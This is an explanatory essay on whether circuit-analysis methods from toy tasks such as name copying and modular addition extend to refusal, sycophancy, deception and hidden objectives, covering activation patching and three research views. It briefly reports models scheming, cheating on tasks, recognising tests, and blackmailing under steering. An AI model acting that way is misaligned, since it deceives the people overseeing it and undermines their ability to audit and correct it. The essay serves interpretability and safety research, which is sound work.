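# Do circuit methods learned on toy behaviours carry over to refusal, sycophancy, deception and hidden objectives?

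## Circuit analysis and the toy behaviours it was developed on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to work out which parts of a model, usually a language model, produce a given behaviour and what each part contributes. They developed most of their methods on toy behaviours, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers. These are harmless, narrow tasks with short prompts and checkable answers, and researchers chose them because they are easy to analyse.

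Much of the interest in circuit analysis comes from people who want to know why a model refuses a dangerous request, why it flatters a user, whether it is deceiving someone, or whether it pursues an objective that its developers don't know about. Researchers disagree about how far work on toy behaviours helps explain these behaviours. The question is difficult partly because several things might carry over, and one can do so without the others: the expectation that a small set of components produces a behaviour, the experimental tools for finding those components, and researchers' working habits.

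### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes vectors of numbers, called activations, for each token.

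The residual stream is a vector at each token that connects all the layers. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads it and adds its output to it, and the model computes the logits from its final value.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier token (how strongly it "attends" there) and copies over a transformed version of that token's information in proportion to the weight. An MLP block works on one token at a time, passing the residual stream through a large set of simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144.

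Since every component reads from and writes to the same stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. The claim is interesting only if the subset is small. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuits for simple tasks often include less than 5% of a model's edges.

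### Activation patching

To test whether a component causes a behaviour, researchers replace its activation and observe the output. The standard version of this test is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Rome" and "Paris". Here, the first prompt is the "clean" one and the second is the "corrupted" one.

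1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer.
5. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose it is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the corrupted run and 2.5 on the patched run. The clean and corrupted runs differ by 4 − (−2) = 6, and the patch recovers 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5 of that, or 75%. If the patched component is in a late layer, part of that 75% may come from earlier components, because the late component inherits what they computed and patching it can restore their contribution along with its own. The percentages for different components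 therefore need not add up to 100.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple example of how the tests can disagree. If the output depends on A and B both being right, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough by itself, restoring one works, but corrupting one alone does nothing. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss components that matter.

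Patching picks up only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will find components that distinguish the two people but miss any component that represents the fact that the answer should be a country. The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit and so appear to recover the correct one.

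Researchers test a candidate circuit as a whole by keeping its activations at their clean values, corrupting everything outside it, and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that the circuit reproduces by itself. In the invented example, a circuit that gave a logit difference of 3.4 on its own would have a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 90%. High faithfulness shows that the circuit is sufficient under the test conditions, but not whether the model has other ways of producing the behaviour or whether the circuit also does much else.

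### The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

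The team started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, a refinement in which the replaced activation affects only chosen components further on. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven classes. In roughly the order in which information flows, the classes are these:

- Previous token heads copy information about each token onto the one after it, so that the word following the first "John" carries a trace of "John".
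- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position, which also signals that the name is a repeat.
- Induction heads act at the same place and deliver the same message by another route. They use the trace to find the word after the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject), four in number, act at the last word of the prompt. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the name movers, whose attention to "John" falls as a result.
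- Name mover heads, of which there are three, also act at the last word. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Eight backup name mover heads normally do not carry the name to the output, but start to do so when the regular name movers are out of action.

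To measure faithfulness, the team replaced every attention head's output outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is mentioned twice. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which is 87% of the model's performance. (The percentage here is a plain ratio to the full model's score, without a corrupted run as the floor.)

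Most people remember that figure and the diagram of heads, but the paper's other tests gave less favourable results. When the team knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. That experiment alone would have made the name movers look unimportant. The team guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

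A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone could not be used to judge which account was better. The paper therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for randomly chosen heads, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect. The analysis also left out the MLP blocks, although the model could not do the task when all of those after the first layer were knocked out.

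The circuit had some predictive value. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They conceded that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

They also expected the phenomena they had seen in one narrow case to occur more widely. Later work supports this for the same task. Tigges and colleagues followed the openly available Pythia models, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads lost their role during training and other heads took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same and was similar in the larger models. So a description of the algorithm carries over between models better than a list of heads does. Tigges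 and colleagues warned that the results might differ on harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways.

### Modular addition

A second classic study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), analysed a far simpler model in more depth. The model was a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 sum to 150, so the answer is 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these, and began to get the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed jump in accuracy is known as grokking.

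The question was what it had learned in the meantime. The answer is a piece of trigonometry. Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding then means turning, and going past 113 brings one back to the start. The model represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called a frequency. It then combines the two inputs by the standard identities:

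cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This gives the angle of the sum. To score each possible answer *c*, the model turns back by the angle of *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The result reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when *c* is the right remainder. With one frequency the margin is tiny, because some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The model therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

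The evidence for this account is among the strongest in the field. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output sharply raised the model's error. Keeping only those five lowered the error by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by a formula in a single frequency. The researchers could write down what the parts compute as well as identify which ones matter.

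Nanda and colleagues cautioned that this network was trained on one task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits on much harder tasks. They also noted that the analysis had taken a great deal of manual effort. Even modular addition has more than one solution. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers using either this "Clock" algorithm or a less familiar one that they called "Pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that the same work showed one model can contain several algorithms at once.

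### What made these tasks tractable

Researchers chose these tasks deliberately. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, uses the name-copying task because it "has the right shape": a single-token answer is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is already a literature on the circuit. Each new study adds to that literature and gives later researchers more reason to choose the same task, which helps to explain why the same few tasks recur in the field.

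Five features did most of the work:

- The answer is one token, so a logit difference captures the behaviour in a single number.
- Matched pairs of prompts exist that differ only in the thing under study.
- The experimenter knows the correct answer.
- The input is short. With 144 heads and about fifteen tokens, there are only a couple of thousand places to patch.
- The whole behaviour happens in one forward pass, meaning one trip through the layers. A longer reply needs a new pass for every token, and each pass takes the earlier output as part of its input.

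The table compares these features with those of a refusal of a harmful request, a sycophantic reply (one that tells users what they want to hear), a lie, and an objective that a model pursues without disclosing it.

| | Toy behaviour | Refusal | Sycophantic reply | Lie | Hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | Yes | Partly: the opening words often settle it, but a model can also start to comply and then stop | Sometimes: agreeing with a wrong answer, yes; flattering feedback on an essay, no | Only in artificial true-or-false set-ups | No: it shows as a tendency across many replies |
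| Matched prompt pairs | Yes: swap one name | Roughly: a harmful and a harmless request usually differ in topic too | Fairly good: the same question with and without the user's opinion | Hard: the pair must change the intent to deceive and nothing else | Hard: the investigator does not know what to vary |
| Known correct answer | Yes | Mostly, with disputed borderline cases | For facts; much less for matters of taste | The truth may be known, but what the model represents as true must be known as well | No: finding it is the task |
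| Short input | Yes | Often, though attempts to get round a refusal can be long | Often, though it can build up over a conversation | Often needs a scenario that gives a reason to lie | May need many conversations |
| One forward pass | Yes | Perhaps, for the first token of the reply | Only in the one-word cases | Rarely, if the model reasons or plans first | No |

Refusal comes closest to the toy case, so it makes sense that researchers later looked for a refusal circuit. A hidden objective fails on nearly every row. The second row may be the most serious, because patching can't separate the difference being studied from other differences between the paired prompts. If a harmful prompt and its harmless partner also differ in subject matter, a component that tracks the subject will look as though it tracks the harm. Fixing this requires a better pair of prompts rather than more computing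 power, and nobody may know how to write such a pair for a hidden objective.

### How tidy benign circuits look in 2026

This assumes that toy behaviours have the tidy circuits that the early papers suggested. Researchers can now check this assumption because they can extract circuits automatically and in large numbers.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including name copying, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block with a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They tested for consistency, meaning that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and specificity, meaning that a circuit matters more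 to its own task than other tasks' circuits do.

Consistency was high, with the task's circuit covering a median of 89% of the circuit for a single prompt under their main scoring method. But there was almost no specificity. Knocking out a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more under a second scoring method. With single neurons as the units, this gap rose to between 27 and 29 points, but the task circuit covered only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. They hoped for better results from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active and supposedly interpretable features. In the one model they tried, these features behaved much like neurons.

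Some of the overlap between tasks is almost inevitable because the models have so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components, and under the main scoring method more than nine tenths of the circuit components in the Gemma models were MLP blocks. Two such circuits, drawn mostly from the same 26 blocks, can hardly avoid sharing most of their components. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a whole MLP block is too large a unit to reveal anything specific about a task than that different tasks use the same algorithm. The original name-copying study avoided this problem by leaving out the MLP blocks.

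The results also differed between the two classic tasks, addition and name copying. Knocking out the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, which suggests that addition is fairly separate. The neuron circuit for name copying was not specific to any task. Knocking it out left accuracy on name copying unchanged, which fits the early finding that attention heads do much of the computation for that task.

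Another of Li and Subramani's results makes it harder to speak of "the" circuit for a task. Their two scoring methods, applied to the same task, produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. The main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

Such differences do not necessarily mean that models do the same task in many different ways. For *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, later sees its beginning again, and must supply the next token. They varied only how often the tokens appeared in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens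 were larger. Yet edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. When they repeated the extraction under identical conditions, they also got different circuits that did the same job, and they conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs.

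Their method could have detected a real difference, since it did so in small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules. They did not look for differences between token positions or inside components, so such differences remain possible. They also found that a common faithfulness test is too lenient. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the edges the search selected, can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

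However, structural differences between circuits sometimes reflect differences in function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of one task and reports average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked properly on the other's prompts. The only way to distinguish these pairs from circuits that differ only in structure is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. This requires prompts with a known right answer, which the table suggests will be scarce for safety behaviours.

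Researchers thus had some reason to doubt that each behaviour has one small, separate circuit before anyone applied that idea to refusal or deception. There is less reason to doubt the patching experiments, since researchers found the problems largely by intervening on activations. Li and Subramani also note that their result applies less directly to safety methods that change a direction in activation space (a single line along which activations vary) rather than whole components.

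## Three views on whether circuit methods carry over to safety

Few people in this debate claim that circuit analysis already explains how models deceive or flatter. They disagree about why it doesn't, and about what researchers should do next. Most of the arguments belong to one of three views:

- On the bottom-up view, toy behaviours are the right place to start, and better tools will extend the same kind of analysis to safety behaviours. Its best-known advocates work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.
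- On the sceptical view, toy tasks gave researchers the wrong expectations, and work on safety should start from practical problems or from patterns across the whole network.
- On the pragmatic view, the skills and some of the tools carry over, but the goal of fully reverse-engineering a network does not. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved to this position in 2025.

People who hold these views often work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes among its authors the critic Stephen Casper, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and several researchers at Anthropic.

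### Building up from small parts

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team studying the internal structure of models, explains the reasons for starting small in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He admits that this looks strange when the questions people care about concern whole behaviours, but argues that researchers who start from those questions are easily misled. A network contains a great deal of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis, so a researcher who looks for support will usually find some, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

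His example is an image classifier that recognises dogs' heads. Suppose one layer contains a dog-head detector and the layer before it contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together, the earlier detectors predict a dog's head very accurately, so a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) will find a "dog detector" in the earlier layer, although the network doesn't form one until the next layer. A probe for lying could go wrong in the same way, by picking up things that usually accompany lies.

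Circuits are supposed to protect against this kind of error. Olah argues that if a circuit is small enough, a claim about what it computes becomes a matter of mathematical reasoning. Nanda and colleagues came close to that standard with modular addition. Olah accepts that such claims cover much less than a model's overall behaviour, and he doesn't want researchers to work at this level forever. Programmers rarely think in machine instructions but can go back to them to check a claim about a program, and Olah wants circuits to serve as the same kind of fallback.

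The argument also depends on something recurring from one case to the next, since otherwise researchers would have to work out every behaviour from scratch. Olah points to features, the properties of an input that a network represents internally. Features often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and they reappear in different networks. Most of his examples come from image models. For language models he relies mainly on induction heads, which copy patterns and also appear in the name-copying circuit. A model's overall error drops visibly when it acquires these heads during training, so a very small mechanism can affect the whole model's performance.

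The name-copying algorithm stayed much the same across Pythia models of different sizes, which fits this picture, but this evidence concerns the same task in different models. Extending circuit analysis to safety requires that the parts or patterns found in copying also help explain flattery or deceit. Induction heads might appear in almost any behaviour, since most text contains repetition, without explaining much about why a model deceives someone.

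Olah says the main obstacle is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a typical neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts and has no clear meaning alone. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he called superposition the question on which the field's value for safety will "rise or fall".

Anthropic's advocates can reply that tools have already overcome several obstacles. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the company's researchers found mechanisms for copying and for matching sequences in 2021. Superposition then slowed their progress until they and others turned to sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Next they traced how features interact. When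 someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". On this account, the toy work was an early stage of a programme that has since reached commercial models.

Amodei also argues that developers can't establish that a model is honest without interpretability. Watching what the model says isn't enough, because a deceptive model would try to say the right things. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would have a good chance of revealing tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. He expected the field to achieve this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the nearer goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

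Amodei still held this position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that researchers had mapped circuits for rhyming and for reasoning about what other people think, and that Anthropic had begun using interpretability to audit new models before release. He compares a model to a watch that keeps good time but has a worn part, which its owner can discover only by opening it. He argues that looking inside a model could in principle let people work out what it would do in situations they can't test.

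The weakest step in this argument is from the circuits researchers have found to those they would need. All the circuits Amodei lists are for harmless behaviour. He mentions audits for deception separately and does not claim that they relied on circuits. In his earlier essay, he acknowledges "a gap from abstract theory to practical value" and says that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, out of the millions he expects a model to contain. He also estimates that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million features would be at most 3% of the total.

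How much this matters depends on the goal. Olah would like to support claims such as "a model will never lie" by checking every feature the model has, an idea he calls vague and highly speculative. That requires a complete set of features, so 3% is far too little. An incomplete set could be enough for the weaker goal of detecting most problems if it happened to include the relevant features, but someone would need a reason to believe that it did.

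The best reply to this optimism comes from Google DeepMind's researchers, who worked on sparse autoencoders themselves. They report that the part of the activations these networks fail to reproduce shows no sign of disappearing. Researchers who make the autoencoders larger find new concepts in what had counted as error, so more computing power improves the list of features but doesn't show how close the list is to complete.

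Anthropic's team has continued in the same direction. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. The May issue reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it (artificially strengthening or weakening it) will change the model's behaviour. This is a modest example of what the bottom-up view promises, because knowing the connections makes a practical tool work better. The team presents these results as preliminary. In his remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Olah said his team keeps finding mysterious and even unsettling structures inside models, but he did not say whether circuits would explain them.

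### What toy tasks may have taught wrongly

Stephen Casper made a detailed case against this way of working in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed with Daniel Filan (2023) on a podcast while he was a doctoral student at MIT. He starts from the view that people want interpretability tools to find faults in AI systems where mistakes have serious consequences. He judges the tools by how well they do this, and holds them to the same standard as any other method that might find the faults.

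Casper's central objection is that the usual tasks are unrealistically easy. Because a person can write a short program for name copying, researchers already have a good idea of what the network might be computing. People use neural networks for problems that they can't solve with a short program, so he expects serious failures in advanced systems to have complicated causes. Easy tasks let researchers avoid the hard part of the work, which is coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism.

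He also worries about selection. The papers he reviewed did not explain why they studied the tasks they did, or argue that the tasks were especially relevant to safety. A network contains a huge number of possible subnetworks, and if researchers look at many of them and publish only the ones that make sense, readers will overestimate how often networks make sense. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is also weaker evidence than it seems of how the whole network works. Other researchers have obtained networks that do a task simply by deleting the parameters that don't help with it, so a circuit may be a compressed version of the network that reveals little about how the original works.

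Casper praises the knock-out tests in the name-copying study and thinks the modular addition study left little room for reasonable doubt about its result. He wants exploratory work on toy models to continue, but without taking up most of the field's effort. He asks for evidence that the work is useful and proposes three ways to provide it. Researchers could predict how a system will handle new kinds of input, control it by making targeted changes, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job.

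A network may not use the trivial solution to a toy task, so the claim that toy tasks have trivial solutions is weaker than it looks. To program addition modulo 113, anyone would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used trigonometry instead, and they had to discover this. The mathematics of modular addition is well understood and helped them know where to look, but nobody has a comparable theory of sycophancy.

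Two challenges that Casper set in 2023 also bear on the charge of selection. He published two small networks and asked others to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. One network classified images of handwritten digits, and the other, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that researchers solved both, with some reservations about the second because they explained how the transformer worked but did not recover his rule. Since Casper chose the tasks, the solvers could not have picked ones that suited their methods. But both networks were tiny and each had a definite rule behind it, so the result does little to answer his objection about easy tasks.

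Another common defence is that researchers can try out new ideas on toy problems with little effort, then discard whatever fails on larger models. This is reasonable if they do go on to larger models, but Casper complained that they mostly had not.

His argument allows that better-chosen tasks might solve the problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the difficulty is the kind of system being studied. They argue that a large language model is a complex system, in which a vast number of weak interactions produce behaviour that no component shows by itself. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They think AI researchers should likewise start with large-scale patterns.

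Their more specific argument is about compression. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph. If a paragraph captured what the model does, they suggest, engineers could replace the model with something much smaller. More likely, the paragraph leaves out unusual cases, which safety researchers need to know about because the danger often comes from how a system responds to them.

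They support this with a list of disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different set of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. The team found components that seemed responsible, but these worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

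The Chinchilla result is the most relevant item on that list because it comes from applying circuit analysis to a large model and shows how narrow the resulting explanation can be. Some of the other items, such as saliency maps, are less relevant. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. They do not try to identify circuits, so their failure is evidence against interpretability in general but provides little evidence about the methods developed on toy behaviours.

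Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues, Hendrycks among them, introduced in 2023. Researchers using this approach study patterns of activity across many neurons. They record a model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and find a direction in activation space that separates the two. They can then measure the concept in new activations along that direction, or change the model's behaviour by adding or removing the direction, without knowing which components produced it. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, researchers have used the approach to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests that individual components matter less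 than circuit diagrams imply.

The compression argument has a gap. A short explanation of one behaviour does not imply that the whole model can be compressed, since most of its parameters may serve other purposes. The point about unusual cases still holds, because even an explanation of a single behaviour can leave out exceptions.

But unusual cases are also a problem for the top-down approach, and on this point Olah's argument is stronger. The ideal gas law describes the large-scale behaviour of a gas very well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen requires a theory of the small parts. Similarly, a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers on one set of prompts may stop doing so on others, and researchers can't tell when from the direction alone. His dog-detector example applies to such directions as well. Hendrycks and Hiscott show that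 researchers can change a model's behaviour without understanding its components, but not that they can predict where such a change will fail.

### Keeping the skills and dropping the goal

Some people who helped develop circuit analysis have changed their minds about it. Neel Nanda led the modular addition study, co-wrote the guide to activation patching and runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, says Nanda has given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. By then, Nanda thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods.

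In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had previously aimed at a general, deep understanding of networks. It now works on whatever seems most likely to lead to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and it called on others to do the same. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained the change through case studies that had influenced him.

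Part of the team's reasoning is that progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own, has been disappointing. Besides the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, the post mentions self-repair, the compensation for damage that obscured one of Wang and colleagues' knock-out experiments. The behaviours that matter have also become harder to analyse. A model acting as an agent may write a long chain of reasoning, use software tools and take many turns, and most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour. The team thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but it still regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not claim that it is impossible.

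There are also better things to study now. Models released in 2025 showed signs of scheming, cheating on tasks and recognising when they were being tested. Researchers have become better at building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The flaw gives researchers a known correct answer to check their findings against, which safety behaviours usually lack.

The post's main methodological demand comes from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. During that time the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations while using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what the improvement meant. A perfect score would have been valuable and was unrealistic, and there was no way to convert a somewhat smaller error into knowledge about what the tool could do. The team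 learned more once it used the autoencoders for specific jobs, some of which simpler methods did better. It then decided to give this research a lower priority. (Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this as DeepMind deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, which is broader than the team's own account.)

Each project should therefore have what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that matters for AGI going well, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. If the North Star is finding hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to train a model with a secret goal and see whether investigators who don't know the goal can find it. The result should also be meaningful to people outside the field. "This feature appears to represent the model's awareness of being tested" is weak evidence, whereas "steering with this vector makes the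 model blackmail people more often" is stronger. The team acknowledges that any such test can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only recognises explicit statements of an intention to lie would miss a strategic liar but still score well on a badly designed test.

The team also tells researchers to start with the simplest methods, which are changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering with a direction, and to use more elaborate ones only when these fail. In one of the post's examples, Anthropic used a direction derived from a single pair of prompts to reduce a model's tendency to behave differently when tested, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team now thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove one's own hypotheses and combining several kinds of evidence, and no longer believes that methods which look inside a model are inherently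 more rigorous.

The post's most pointed recommendation for researchers trained on toy behaviours is about which settings to study. It lists settings where open-ended exploration is likely to be productive, such as models that reason at length and real cases of troubling behaviour. It leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and specially built model organisms. The team argues that these are so artificial and so far from the most capable models that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. It accepts that such projects can be excellent, but wants a more convincing North Star and proxy task for them. It can therefore recommend the secret-goal exercise, which uses a model organism, while warning against exploring model organisms without a definite purpose.

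The team acknowledges in the post that this may, strictly speaking, be giving up, but says full reverse-engineering was only ever a means to safety. It believes its researchers' skills, such as designing experiments to separate rival explanations, apply to many other safety problems.

The pragmatic case depends most on the premise that success on a well-chosen task is a good guide to real progress. One critic attacked this premise in 2026, arguing that the approach aims both to understand how the model works and to change a measured outcome, such as how often it deceives, but in practice judges projects only by the outcome. On this view, a project that uses a model's internals takes extra work but has to compete on the outcome with methods that don't use them. Projects continue if they improve the outcome, whether or not they teach anyone anything, and a true discovery about the model gets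 no credit if prompting did better on the task.

The critic gave the example of a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may report something that isn't there. A safety team might find such descriptions useful for a while, but they would not be an explanation, and they could also fail as monitoring if they were false. The critic advised committing openly either to understanding or to the outcome.

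The post already addresses part of this objection. It accepts tasks that test understanding, such as correctly predicting what an intervention will do, so a researcher can meet its requirement without improving any safety measure. But the pressure the critic describes remains, because the team advises people to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and to move on if they can't find a task that confirms the insight. Some true and important ideas take longer than that to produce a testable result. A reader commenting on the post gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

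The Google DeepMind team replies that unguided curiosity is already too common in the field because researchers enjoy it, and that a two-week limit mainly forces them to decide deliberately whether to continue. The post reports that team members disagree about how much of this basic research there should be. It also describes the different approach of Jack Lindsey, who leads a five-person team at Anthropic. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but of little help during the research, and is wary of concentrating on them. Researchers on one of his projects spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they had any definite goal. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful, but attributes this partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

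The team is also impatient because it wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Someone confident that AGI is much further away would have less reason to stop slow research early, though the team says it would want frequent tests even then.

### What divides the three views

Much of the disagreement is about what safety behaviours look like inside a model. On the bottom-up view, they should consist of parts that researchers can identify and connect, as in toy behaviours, but in larger numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect patterns spread across the network that make sense only at a large scale. The DeepMind team suspects a mixture, with some structure that researchers can understand, which accounts for the main features of a behaviour, and many lesser, messy rules of thumb that nobody has made much progress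 in explaining. The answer may also differ between behaviours. If refusal has a simple form and deception does not, success with refusal would be weak evidence that circuit methods will work on deception.

The views also differ on whether controlling a behaviour amounts to explaining it. If removing a direction from a model's activations stops it refusing, that is enough for a supporter of representation engineering. The DeepMind team counts the same result as a successful prediction and therefore as evidence of understanding. For Olah, the main work would remain, because the experiment does not show what produces the direction or what else it represents. The difference matters when conditions change, because someone who knows only that an intervention worked on past prompts has to assume that new prompts are similar. Knowing the mechanism would give them a chance of predicting where the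 intervention will fail.

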